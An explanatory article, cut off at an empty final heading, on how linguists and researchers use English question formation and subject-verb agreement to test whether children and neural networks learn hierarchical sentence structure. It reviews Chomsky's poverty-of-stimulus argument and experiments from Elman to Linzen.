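# Question formation and subject-verb agreement as tests of whether neural language models learn sentence structure

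## Two English rules that depend on sentence structure

Researchers use English question formation and subject-verb agreement to test whether neural networks learn sentence structure. A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The networks behind today's chatbots learn English largely from text, without being given a grammar. The actual rules for questions and agreement are hierarchical, meaning that they refer to phrases and to phrases inside other phrases. Simpler rules that only approximate them, by referring to word order alone, are usually called linear. It is hard to tell from ordinary sentences which kind a network has learned, because in most of them both kinds give the same result. Tests therefore need sentences where the results differ.

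### Phrases, clauses and heads

The words of a sentence form groups that behave as units. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "three parties from Brooklyn" in *Constituency Grammars*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. The whole group can come before a verb, as in "three parties from Brooklyn arrive", but not every word in it can do so alone ("from arrive" is not English). A group like this is a noun phrase, and its central noun is its head noun. The head here is "parties", because it names what arrives.

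A verb phrase is a verb with whatever belongs to it, such as "move" or "see the yak". A noun phrase followed by a verb phrase forms a simple sentence, and the noun phrase is its subject. A clause is, roughly, a verb together with its subject and any objects it needs. The main clause of a sentence is the one that could stand alone. It can contain other clauses, such as a relative clause, which modifies a noun and often begins with "who" or "that". In "my walrus who doesn't sing", the relative clause "who doesn't sing" modifies "walrus".

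Auxiliaries are helping verbs such as "does", "can", "will" and "is". Unlike ordinary verbs, they can change places with the subject to make a question, so "My walrus can move" becomes "Can my walrus move?" "Moves my walrus?" is not modern English, so a speaker has to add "does" and ask "Does my walrus move?" Researchers who study questions therefore favor statements that already contain the auxiliary, such as "My walrus does move", which sounds a little insistent but can be turned into a question just by moving "does". The main auxiliary is the one that belongs to the main clause.

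A tree shows which groups sit inside which. This is the tree for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move":

```
sentence
├── noun phrase (the subject)
│   ├── my
│   ├── walrus          (head noun)
│   └── relative clause
│       ├── who
│       ├── doesn't     (auxiliary of the relative clause)
│       └── sing
├── does                (main auxiliary)
└── verb phrase
    └── move
```

In the tree, "does" is attached directly to the sentence node, while "doesn't" is three levels down, in a clause inside the subject. But "doesn't" comes first in the sentence. Linguists call this centre embedding, where a clause separates a subject from its verb.

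### Forming a question

An English yes/no question consists of an auxiliary, then the subject, then the verb phrase. To turn a statement into a question, a speaker has to choose which auxiliary to move to the front. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) compare two candidate rules: the hierarchical rule MOVE-MAIN, which moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and the linear rule MOVE-FIRST, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

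The rules MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-FIRST both turn "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?" MOVE-MAIN moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, while MOVE-FIRST moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Here the main clause is the whole sentence and its only auxiliary is "does", so both rules move the same word.

In "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", MOVE-MAIN has to use the tree structure. The subject is "my walrus who doesn't sing", so the rule skips the auxiliary inside it and fronts the main clause's auxiliary, "does". The result is the grammatical question "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" MOVE-FIRST fronts the first auxiliary from the left, "doesn't", which produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The relative clause has lost its auxiliary, and the main clause's "does" has not moved.

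The two rules give the same question when the relative clause modifies an object at the end of the sentence. In "My walrus does see the yak who doesn't sing", the main auxiliary is also the first one, so both rules give "Does my walrus see the yak who doesn't sing?" Such sentences also rule out the shortcut "front the last auxiliary", which gets the centre-embedded example right but here produces "Doesn't my walrus does see the yak who sing?"

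### Agreeing with the subject

English present-tense verbs change depending on whether their subject is singular or plural, as in "the key is" and "the keys are." The two candidate rules for agreement are AGREE-SUBJECT, where the verb matches the subject's head noun, and AGREE-RECENT, where it matches the nearest noun before it.

In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the subject is the noun phrase "the keys to the cabinet". Its head is "keys", because "to the cabinet" only specifies which keys. "Keys" is plural, so AGREE-SUBJECT gives "are". AGREE-RECENT uses the nearest noun before the verb, "cabinet", which is singular, so it gives "is" and the ungrammatical "The keys to the cabinet is here".

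An attractor is a noun, like "cabinet" in this sentence, that stands between the subject's head and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. The name comes from psycholinguistics, where "attraction" refers to the errors people make when such a noun leads them to use the wrong verb form. "The keys to the cabinets are here" has a noun in the same place but no attractor, and both rules give the correct verb. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) use the term in this sense in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. Linzen and Baroni's (2020) review, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, defines it more loosely as any noun that intervenes, but the narrower meaning is still in use. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, a paper from September 2026, builds its test sentences from a template that places zero to three attractors, in the narrower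 sense, between subject and verb.

Several plural nouns can come between a singular subject and its verb. Linzen and colleagues found an example on Wikipedia that begins "the ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive". The verb that follows has to be "is", to match "ratio", despite the three plural nouns in between. English doesn't limit how many words can separate a subject from its verb, so a program that looks back over a fixed number of words will eventually fail.

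But such sentences are rare. In *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, Linzen (2018) reports that 95% of the subject-verb pairs in the Wikipedia text had no attractor, and only 0.25% had three or more. A learner that adopted AGREE-RECENT would therefore be right at least 95% of the time, but wrong whenever the nearest noun was an attractor.

### The kinds of network

The learners in these experiments are neural networks of a few standard designs. All of them represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and pass the vectors through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, start out random. For each training example, a program compares the network's output with the desired one and changes the weights slightly to shrink the difference. None of the standard designs has trees or noun phrases built in.

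A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, as its record of everything so far. *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the update as $h_t = g(Uh_{t-1} + We_t)$, where $e_t$ is the vector for the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, $U$ and $W$ are tables of weights, and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. In the cabinet sentence, whatever the network has recorded about "keys" must last through three updates, for "to", "the" and "cabinet", before the verb.

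The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with two additions that help it retain information. It has a second vector, the cell state, and learned gates that control how much of the stored information each new word overwrites. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is similar, with gates but only one vector.

A transformer replaces the word-by-word update with attention, which computes the vector for one position as a weighted sum of the vectors at other positions. The network learns how to weight them. The position before the verb can therefore draw on "keys" directly, however many words lie between. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, call the transformer "the standard architecture for building large language models".

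The terms "language model" and "sequence-to-sequence model" describe what a network does, and recurrent networks and transformers can both do either task. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Training it requires only plain text. If a passage continues "the cat" with "is", training adjusts the weights so that "is" becomes more probable in similar places. To test the model on agreement, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is".

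A sequence-to-sequence model produces an output sentence from an input sentence, as in translation. Its encoder turns the input into one or more vectors, and its decoder generates the output from them one word at a time. For questions, the input is a statement such as "my walrus does move" plus a marker for the task, and the desired output is "does my walrus move?" Researchers usually generate the sentence pairs needed for training from a small artificial grammar.

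### Training where the rules agree, testing where they part

The worked sentences fit into one table.

| Sentence | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move | Does my walrus move? | Does my walrus move? | yes |
| My walrus does see the yak who doesn't sing | Does my walrus see the yak who doesn't sing? | Does my walrus see the yak who doesn't sing? | yes |
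| My walrus who doesn't sing does move | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | no |
| The keys to the cabinets … here | are | are | yes |
| The keys to the cabinet … here | are | is | no |

Suppose a researcher trains a network only on examples from the "yes" rows. Both rules fit all of these examples, so the training set is ambiguous. The researcher then tests the network on the "no" rows, which serve as a generalisation set. The training set contains no sentences of this kind, so the network's output on them shows which rule it learned.

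In tests of question formation, a network that was never trained on subjects with relative clauses might fail on the withheld sentences for that reason alone. To avoid this problem, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained their networks both to form questions and to copy statements unchanged. The copying task included statements like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", so only the corresponding questions were missing from training.

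A learner that uses MOVE-FIRST should score 100% on new sentences of the familiar types, because the two rules give the same result there. On the withheld type it should score 0%, because it always puts the wrong auxiliary first. Choosing between the two auxiliaries at random would give about 50%.

The zero depends on which sentences are tested. McCoy and colleagues left out sentences whose two auxiliaries are the same, such as two uses of "does", because MOVE-FIRST would begin those questions correctly by luck. They also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary. In "My walrus who the yaks do see does move", a network could choose "does" merely because "walrus" is singular, without identifying the main clause. The test sentences therefore often pair "does" with "doesn't".

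Real networks come close to this pattern. In their 2020 experiments, McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each network design and reported the median. An LSTM with attention produced exactly the right output for 100% of familiar sentences but began only 1% of the withheld questions with the main auxiliary. To test agreement, they had networks change past-tense sentences to the present tense, which requires choosing between a singular and a plural verb. Four designs scored 100% on familiar sentences and 0% on withheld ones.

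A perfect score on familiar sentences is therefore no evidence about the rule, and models can reach it early in training. Mueller and Linzen (2023) trained transformers on such data in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*. Accuracy on familiar types had generally reached 100% by the first check, after 500 of about 7,500 training steps, and it stayed there. Mueller and Linzen could not use it to choose when in training to measure the rule, so they averaged the generalisation score over all their checks.

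When the data fit more than one generalisation, the learner's choice depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour one over the others. McCoy and colleagues explain this with an invented word. If someone shows you a blue triangle and calls it a "blick", you might conclude that "blick" means triangle or that it means blue thing, and the example fits both. Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument credits children with an innate bias towards hierarchical rules. For networks, Mueller and Linzen count any factor that has this effect as an inductive bias, including what a network learned from earlier training on other text.

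A learner with a bias toward one rule may still be able to learn another. McCoy and colleagues trained a plain GRU on ambiguous questions, and it nearly always followed MOVE-FIRST. When they added training questions that fit MOVE-MAIN but not MOVE-FIRST, a GRU of the same design put the right auxiliary first 100% of the time.

A preference for MOVE-MAIN also does not establish a general bias towards hierarchical rules. It might come from a peculiarity of the question data, such as which word pairs are common. McCoy and colleagues also ran the agreement task because a learner with a general hierarchical bias should choose AGREE-SUBJECT as well as MOVE-MAIN.

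## Children's questions and the first network tests, 1965 to 2015

The question test began as an argument about how children learn language. The linguist Noam Chomsky observed in 1965 that English question formation depends on phrase structure, and he later made this his best-known evidence that children start out with some knowledge of how languages work. Pullum and Scholz count eight or nine works in which he used the example (*Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, 2002). In 1980 Chomsky named this reasoning the argument from poverty of the stimulus, where the stimulus is the speech a child hears.

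For questions, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Children learning English come to follow MOVE-MAIN, and they do not go through a stage of following MOVE-FIRST.
2. Most of the questions they hear, such as "Is the dog in the corner hungry?", fit both rules.
3. Questions that fit MOVE-MAIN alone, such as "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?", are so rare that a child may never hear one.
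4. A learner with no prior preference for hierarchical rules would not reliably arrive at MOVE-MAIN from such input.
5. So children have a prior preference for hierarchical rules.

Anyone can check the premise that the simple questions fit both rules by applying the rules to them. The other premises are empirical, and researchers have disputed all of them. Chomsky's conclusion goes further than line 5. He held that the preference for hierarchical rules is innate and belongs to a faculty specific to language, which he calls Universal Grammar. The premises alone do not establish this, because the preference could come from something more general, such as a preference for simple explanations.

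### What children say

Chomsky claimed that people hardly ever produce the deciding questions. Pullum and Scholz pointed out that this is a problem for his first premise, because if the questions are that rare, some adults might have learned MOVE-FIRST without anyone noticing. Recordings of ordinary conversation won't settle the matter, so researchers have to prompt children to ask these questions.

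Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, had thirty children aged 3 years 2 months to 5 years 11 months form questions. An adult gave each child a prompt such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy" (Jabba was a doll). The prompt contains the statement in its normal word order, so the child had to form the question. The MOVE-MAIN rule gives "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse happy?" and the MOVE-FIRST rule gives "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

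No child produced a MOVE-FIRST question, but the children did make other errors. Some doubled the auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", and some started again halfway through, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?" Both auxiliaries in the prompt are "is", so the doubled questions don't show which one the child copied to the front. Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment on the nature of the errors, and a third to test whether children form questions from the meaning of the subject instead of its grammatical role. They concluded that children "unerringly hypothesize structure-dependent rules" (linguists use "structure-dependent" to mean hierarchical) and that the meaning of the noun phrase does not affect the rule.

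Another possible reason for the missing errors is that the sentences sound odd to children, whatever rule they have for questions. "Is the boy who smoking is crazy?" puts "smoking" straight after "who", and children almost never hear those words together. *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?* (Ambridge, Rowland and Pine, 2008) reports two elicitation studies that pursued this idea. Children occasionally made MOVE-FIRST errors, and the pattern of their doubled auxiliaries suggested that they were sensitive to which words they had heard next to each other. Even at six and seven, the children got only about 65% of these complex questions right.

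The word "unerringly" is therefore too strong, but a weaker form of the first premise still holds. A child who followed MOVE-FIRST would make the error nearly every time, whereas children make it only occasionally. Their strong preference for MOVE-MAIN still needs an explanation.

### What children hear

Chomsky claimed that the deciding questions are so rare that you could search a vast amount of speech without finding one, but he gave no counts. Pullum and Scholz searched a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text containing about 23,000 questions. The fifteenth was of the right kind ("How fundamental are the changes these events portend?"), and so were several more of the first 500. They also found three in a single recording of adults talking to a two-year-old called Nina, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?"

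That last example is not a yes/no question, but Pullum and Scholz argue that it serves the same purpose. The matching statement is roughly "the other dolly that was in here is there". A speaker using MOVE-FIRST would move "was" to the front and ask "Where was the other dolly that in here is?" A child who hears the real question therefore has evidence against that rule.

Pullum and Scholz estimated from the newspaper that at least 1% of questions are deciding ones. They combined this with a study of how much speech American children hear. A child in a family on welfare, the group that heard the least, would hear about 10 million words by the age of three, or 2.5 million utterances at four words each. If 30% of those are questions, the child hears 750,000 questions, and 1% of those is 7,500. Pullum and Scholz asked their opponents to say why 7,500 examples, or even 750, should be too few.

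The 1% figure is the weak point, because speech to toddlers differs from the prose of the *Wall Street Journal*. Legate and Yang (2002) replied in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* with complete counts for two children in CHILDES, a public archive of recorded conversations with children. They found that Pullum and Scholz had taken their three examples from the one recording, out of 56 of Nina, that had the most such sentences.

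| Child | Adult sentences | Questions among them | Deciding yes/no questions | Deciding "wh-" questions (what, where, who) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 46,499 | 20,651 | 0 | 14 |
| Adam | 20,372 | 8,889 | 0 | 4 |

Some of the eighteen are also doubtful. In "What is the animal that says cockadoodledoo?", a child might take "what" as the subject, in which case no auxiliary has moved past anything. Legate and Yang put three of Nina's sentences and two of Adam's in this group. The psychologist Brian MacWhinney later searched about three million utterances addressed to children and found one yes/no question of the deciding type.

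To judge whether such numbers are too small, Legate and Yang compared them with another choice that children settle at about the same age. English-speaking toddlers leave out subjects ("want cookie") until they are about three. The evidence that English requires a subject includes sentences with an empty "there", as in "there's a duck", since languages that let speakers drop subjects don't need such a word. These sentences make up about 1.2% of what adults say to children. If children settle both choices at three, Legate and Yang reason, the evidence for both should be about equally common. But Nina's fourteen sentences are only 0.03% of the total, forty times less. (The figure they print, 0.068%, is the share of questions, which is not comparable with 1.2% of sentences.)

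The yardstick assumes that the two choices are equally hard and that the learner starts out neutral between them. A learner with a slight lean towards MOVE-MAIN would need fewer examples. Legate and Yang also assume that a child has learned the rule by the age of their youngest comparison children, which looks early if six-year-olds still get a third of these questions wrong. Even a low percentage can amount to hundreds of questions. If a child hears 750,000 questions by the age of three, as Pullum and Scholz assumed, about 500 of them would be deciding ones at Nina's rate and about 340 at Adam's.

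So the third premise is very nearly true of yes/no questions but, strictly speaking, false of questions in general. The number of examples a learner needs depends on how the learner uses them. Robert Freidin, a linguist cited by Pullum and Scholz, had noted that even plentiful examples would not rule out every wrong rule. "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" shows that English allows speakers to front the main auxiliary, but not that it forbids fronting the other one. A child could hear thousands of such questions and still think that any auxiliary can be fronted. To reject that rule, the learner has to draw some conclusion from the fact that certain sentences never occur.

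### Simple recurrent networks and agreement

Researchers can test what a learner can do with such input by building one. Jeffrey Elman introduced a suitable network, the simple recurrent network, in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). It is the most basic kind of recurrent network, without gates, and is trained only to predict the next word. Elman gave each word its own input unit, so the input did not mark words as nouns or verbs, or as singular or plural. The network had to learn these distinctions from word order.

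In 1991 Elman applied the network to agreement, using sentences he generated from a small artificial language with nested relative clauses, such as "boys who like the girl who Mary hates hate Mary". The main verb "hate" has to be plural to match "boys", but AGREE-RECENT would give "hates" because the nearest noun is "Mary". After training, the network predicted verbs of the right number across several levels of embedding.

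However, *A Connectionist Investigation of Linguistic Arguments from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lewis and Elman, 2001) reports that the network succeeded only if the training sentences started simple and grew more complex, or if its memory was short at first and lengthened gradually. The training sentences also settled which rule was right, which the deciding questions do not do for a child. In many of the training sentences, the subject and the nearest noun differed in number, so AGREE-RECENT would have made prediction errors. Elman's result shows that a network can learn long-distance agreement when the data require it.

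People also make agreement errors. Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, studied sentences like "The cost of the improvements have not yet been estimated", in which "have" wrongly agrees with "improvements". In three experiments they asked speakers to complete sentences from their opening words, varying the number of each noun and whether it named something living. Errors were more frequent when the head noun and the noun next to the verb differed in number. *Constructing Subject-Verb Agreement in Speech* reports the same effect in Italian, using the same task. These speakers know the rule and would correct the sentence on paper. One wrong verb after an attractor is thus weak evidence that a speaker, or a network, uses AGREE-RECENT. Comparing the error rates in sentences with and without attractors gives better evidence.

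### Predicting questions from simpler sentences

Lewis and Elman applied the same kind of network to Chomsky's questions. They wanted to show that a learner without grammatical knowledge can form the right questions without hearing any of the deciding ones. Their first artificial language had simple questions such as "is the little girl pretty?" and other sentence types in which noun phrases could contain relative clauses ("the boy who is smiling"). No question had a relative clause in its subject. They trained the network on three sets of 50,000 examples in sequence, with questions growing rarer and noun phrases more complex, as happens in speech to children. Then they presented "is the boy who is smoking crazy?" one word at a time and recorded the network's predictions.

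After "is the boy", the network predicted "who" as one possibility, though no training question had continued that way. After "who" it predicted an auxiliary, and after "is" a participle such as "smoking". After "is the boy who is smoking", it predicted an adjective. The training data never had an adjective straight after a participle, so Lewis and Elman inferred that the network had learned a general category of noun phrase and was treating "the boy who is smoking" as one. It never predicted a participle right after "who", as the MOVE-FIRST question would require.

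In a second experiment, they matched the mix of sentence types in the network's input to recordings of twelve English-speaking children and their mothers. The results were similar. As training went on, the network's prediction error stayed low on the grammatical question and rose on the ungrammatical one. The network also persistently tended to predict a second auxiliary after the relative clause ("is the boy who is smoking is ..."), much like the doubled auxiliaries that children produce. Current projects match a network's input to a child's on a much larger scale, training networks on about as much text as a child hears.

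Lewis and Elman's test did not show whether their network had solved Chomsky's puzzle, which concerns the relation between a statement and its question. A network can predict the next word without connecting the two. Their network could give the right sentence a higher probability just by learning that "who" precedes an auxiliary, without representing that the "is" at the front of the question belongs with "crazy".

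### Two-word statistics

Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen showed how little was needed to prefer the right sentence. They used a bigram model, which knows only how often each word follows each other word. In an early version of the work, Reali and Christiansen (2003), in *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument*, trained it on 10,082 sentences that nine mothers had spoken to children aged 13 to 21 months. None of these was a deciding question. The model estimates the probability of a word given the previous one as

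$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{c(w_{i-1}w_i)}{c(w_{i-1})} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{c(w_i)}{N}$$

where $c$ counts occurrences in the training text and $N$ is the number of words in it. The first term is the ordinary share of cases in which the word follows. The second, the word's overall frequency, keeps the probability above zero when a pair never occurred. Multiplying these values along a sentence gives the sentence's probability.

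Reali and Christiansen then made 100 pairs such as "Is the cat that is in the game old?" and "Is the cat that in the game is old?" and counted how often the two-word model gave the grammatical version the higher probability. It did so in 95 pairs, and a model using three-word sequences did so in 92. The fuller study, *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* (2005), reported 96% for the two-word model and similar success for small neural networks. Reali and Christiansen concluded that Chomsky's followers had underestimated the information in ordinary speech to children.

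A bigram model does not represent phrases, so it cannot be using MOVE-MAIN. Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment to find out what it uses instead. Their model chose correctly in 87 of 100 pairs. They then examined the word pairs that differ between the two versions of a sentence. These are the probabilities for one example, multiplied by 100,000.

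| Question | Differing word pairs | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the little boy who is crying hurt? | who is: 134.84 | is crying: 0.04 | crying hurt: 0.03 |
| Is the little boy who crying is hurt? | who crying: 0.04 | crying is: 7.18 | is hurt: 0.03 |

The values 0.04 and 0.03 appear in both rows and cancel out, because these word pairs never occurred in training and the model uses the frequency of the second word instead. The remaining values are 134.84 and 7.18, so the model gives the grammatical question about nineteen times the probability of the ungrammatical one. The pair "who is" accounts for the whole difference. Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the 87 successes to "who is" or "that is".

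The mothers had said "who is" twelve times and "that is" twenty-three times, in sentences like "Who is in there?" and "That is a rose," but never in a relative clause. The model was choosing the right question because English happens to use the same words for asking, for pointing and for introducing relative clauses. When Kam and colleagues relabelled the relative pronouns to separate them from the other uses, the model chose correctly in only 18% of pairs, chose wrongly in 36% and tied in the rest.

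They also tested the model on questions without the word pair that had happened to help it. MOVE-MAIN handles these questions in the same way as the others, so a child who had learned it would get them right. The model got 35% right on questions with relative clauses such as "the wagon your sister is pushing". On questions with "does", such as "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?", it got 49%, about what guessing would give. After training on Dutch, it got 32.5% right on 40 Dutch pairs.

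This reply removed the main example of a learner doing without hierarchical rules. Kam and colleagues acknowledged that it didn't prove the input is too poor, since stronger statistical learners might find cues that a bigram model misses. But it also weakened Lewis and Elman's result, because their network might have relied on equally local cues. Anyone who tests a model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences has to rule out local cues first.

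### Weighing simplicity against fit

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, approached the fourth premise from a different side. They asked which grammar an ideal learner ought to choose, given the speech that a child hears, if nothing in the learner favoured hierarchical grammars as such. Their answer uses Bayes' rule,

$$P(G \mid D) \propto P(D \mid G)\,P(G)$$

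where $G$ is a grammar and $D$ the observed sentences. The prior $P(G)$ is higher for simpler grammars, meaning those with fewer and shorter rules. The likelihood $P(D \mid G)$ is higher for grammars that fit closely, in the sense that they allow the observed sentences and not much else.

A grammar that does well on one factor can do badly on the other. A grammar that lists every sentence fits perfectly, but it gets longer with each new sentence. A grammar that allows any words in any order is tiny, but it spreads its probability over so much nonsense that each real sentence gets almost none. A grammar with phrases falls between these two in size and fit. It can define a noun phrase once, with an optional relative clause, and use that definition for both subjects and objects, whereas a grammar without phrases has to spell out the same sequences separately for each position.

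Perfors and colleagues compared grammars with and without phrases on speech addressed to Adam, with each word replaced by its part of speech. On a small sample of the most common sentence types, the simple grammars without phrases scored best. As more sentence types were added, those grammars became more repetitive, which counted against them, and the phrase-based grammar scored better. Adam never heard a yes/no question with a relative clause in the subject, but the phrase-based grammar allowed such questions by combining its rule for questions with its rule for noun phrases.

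The learner has a built-in ability to represent hierarchical grammars and a built-in preference for short ones. But that preference isn't specific to language, so the result bears on Chomsky's stronger conclusion and leaves line 5 of the argument more or less intact. The winning grammar defines which word sequences are questions but, like Lewis and Elman's network, doesn't specify how a statement relates to its question.

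Other researchers looked for the source of hierarchy in meaning. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014) review proposals about innate grammar in *Child language acquisition* and argue that an inborn principle of structure dependence would not make the child's task simpler, because a child who knows that rules refer to phrases still has to discover what the phrases of English are. Fitz and Chang (2017) built a network that produces sentences from a structured representation of what the speaker means. It learned to ask complex yes/no questions without examples of them in its input, and while learning it made errors, such as doubled auxiliaries, about as often as children do. The meanings the network receives are already hierarchical, so the experiment leaves open where that hierarchy comes from.

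### Withholding the deciding questions

None of these learners had to turn a statement into a question, as Chomsky described. By the mid-2000s there was also a cleaner way to test what a learner prefers. Colin Wilson (2006), in *Learning Phonology with Substantive Bias*, taught adults an invented sound pattern in which "k" turns into "ch" before certain vowels. Some learners heard the change only before an "e"-like vowel, others only before an "i"-like one. Wilson then tested everyone on the vowel they had not heard. People trained on "e" tended to extend the change to "i", but people trained on "i" mostly did not extend it to "e". For both groups, the training data were consistent with either extending the change or not, so the difference had to come from the learners. Tests of syntax can use the same design, with an ambiguous training set and a generalisation set.

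Researchers can control every sentence a neural network receives, which they cannot do with a child. Frank and Mathis (2007), in *Transformational Networks*, used this control to test Chomsky's scenario on a simple recurrent network. They doubted Lewis and Elman's test because next-word prediction does not involve the relation between a statement and its question, and because of Kam and colleagues' early results on bigrams. They therefore trained their network to turn statements into questions.

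They first had to check that such a network can output a whole sequence from memory. The network read up to eight letters, then a cue to repeat or reverse them, and had to produce the result one letter at a time. It did this extremely well on new sequences, so memory for short strings was not an obstacle.

For the main experiment, the network read a statement word by word, followed by a cue. It had to reproduce the statement after the cue DECL and produce the matching question after QUEST. It had 100 hidden units and a vocabulary of about thirty words. Frank and Mathis generated 100,000 training statements, half with each cue, averaging five and a half words. About 8% contained a relative clause. The only combination they withheld was QUEST after a statement whose subject contains a relative clause. Training did include such statements with DECL, which served the same purpose as the copying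 task in McCoy and colleagues' 2018 revival of the experiment.

The network was nearly perfect on the sentence types it had trained on, and its few errors replaced a word with another of the same class. It never produced the right question for the withheld type, even ignoring the choice of particular words, nor did it produce the MOVE-FIRST question. It usually gave a well-formed question of a type it had trained on, which tended to keep either the length of the input or a run of its words. Frank and Mathis got the same outcome when they varied the number of hidden units, the vocabulary and the training settings. They suspected that the network had learned a sort of grammar of permitted outputs that kept it from producing unfamiliar sequences, regardless of what it had learned about forming the question.

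If so, the full output could not show which rule the network had learned. At the suggestion of the linguist Bill Idsardi, the researchers scored only the first word. For the statement "A boy who can love some lizards must cough", a question formed by MOVE-MAIN begins with "must" and one formed by MOVE-FIRST begins with "can". The network produces this word before it reaches the part of the sentence that it can't produce. First-word accuracy, now a standard score in this line of work, comes from this test.

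Frank and Mathis ran it on 161 sentences, using "can", "must" and verbs without an auxiliary, for which the question needs "does". The network's average activation of the correct auxiliary at the first position, which can be read as a probability, was 0.45. A network that followed MOVE-MAIN would average close to 1, and one that followed MOVE-FIRST would average close to 0.

The activation of the correct word varied widely around this average. It was practically zero for "can" and much higher for "must" and "does". The network was also unlikely to begin with the right word when the relative clause contained no auxiliary, as in "a boy who loves some lizards can cough", and did much better when the clause contained "can" or "must". Frank and Mathis interpreted the success with "must" and "does" as a sign of some sensitivity to structure. A simpler explanation, which they had listed as a possibility,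 would account for part of this success. A network that tends to produce "must" and "does" in any sentence would also score well on those words and fail on "can". Under either explanation, the network's choice depended on facts that are irrelevant to MOVE-MAIN.

Frank and Mathis concluded that simple recurrent networks can find structural patterns but have trouble ignoring linear ones. They saw a similar weakness when they trained networks to interpret pronouns. *The Acquisition of Anaphora by Simple Recurrent Networks* (2013) reports that particular sequences of noun, verb and pronoun influenced the network's interpretation even where they were grammatically irrelevant, and that the resulting errors were unlike those people make. Chomsky's argument was about how children manage to disregard linear patterns, so Frank and Mathis held that it still stood.

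Their experiment supports the fourth premise for one kind of learner, a small recurrent network that starts with random weights and trains on an artificial language. Other starting weights gave similar results. But the network did not learn MOVE-FIRST either, so the experiment does not show which rule a network would learn if it could carry out both.

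## Subject-verb agreement as a test of neural networks, 2016 to 2020

Frank and Mathis could not tell which rule their network had learned, partly because it failed to produce whole questions, as the task required. Agreement is a much simpler task, in which the network only has to choose between two forms of one verb. It also doesn't require an artificial language, since in ordinary text the writer has already chosen the form of every present-tense verb. Linzen and colleagues turned agreement into a test in 2016, and much of the later work on it reuses their sentences or disputes their conclusions.

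### Predicting the number of the next verb

In the number prediction task, a network reads the words before a present-tense verb, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. The correct answer is the form the writer used, so a program can make training examples by finding present-tense verbs and noting their form, without working out which noun is the subject. Linzen and colleagues extracted about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia this way. They trained on 9% of them and tested on 90%, to have enough test sentences to include rare constructions. They then used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations in a sentence, only to sort the test sentences by difficulty.

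The network was an LSTM with just 50 hidden units. It received each word as an arbitrary code with no information about spelling, so it could not use the "-s" at the end of "keys" and had to learn from the labels which nouns are plural. Across 20 training runs, it chose the wrong grammatical number in an average of 0.83% of the test sentences.

To interpret that figure, Linzen and colleagues trained similar LSTMs on the nouns alone, so that "The keys to the cabinet" became "keys cabinet". This removed the words that show how the nouns relate to each other, such as "to" and "that". These noun-only baselines still made errors in only 4.2% of sentences with common nouns as input, and 4.5% when the input also included names and pronouns. They did this well because few Wikipedia sentences contain attractors.

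When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full LSTM's error rate rose to about 6% (6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones), while the two noun-only baselines reached 46.4% and 40%. Linzen and colleagues also measured error rates by number of attractors, using only sentences in which every noun between the subject and the verb was an attractor. "The roses in the vase by the door are red" qualifies, but "The roses in the vase by the chairs are red" does not, because the plural "chairs" could help a network that follows AGREE-RECENT. With four attractors, the full LSTM was wrong 17.6% of the time and the noun-only baselines up to 84%. The LSTM had therefore learned something better than AGREE-RECENT, which fails on all of these sentences. It had not fully learned AGREE-SUBJECT, however, because its error rate increased with each added attractor.

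An average over all sentences almost completely hides these differences. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, counted 561 sentences with four attractors among the 1.21 million in the test set. A network that got all 561 wrong and everything else right would have an average error of less than 0.05%.

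The LSTM's error rate barely changed with up to 15 words between the subject and the verb, as long as none of them was a noun. Among sentences with exactly one attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with one that began with a word like "that" or "who", and 25% with one that omitted this word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". The network evidently relied on such words to detect the start of a clause, and one of its units switched from the old subject to the new one at "that".

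Other errors had more to do with vocabulary. For "The ship that the player drives has a very high speed", most of the 20 trained networks predicted a plural verb, although the sentence contains no plural noun. Linzen and colleagues suspected that the networks had treated "drives" as a plural noun.

### Training without grammatical labels

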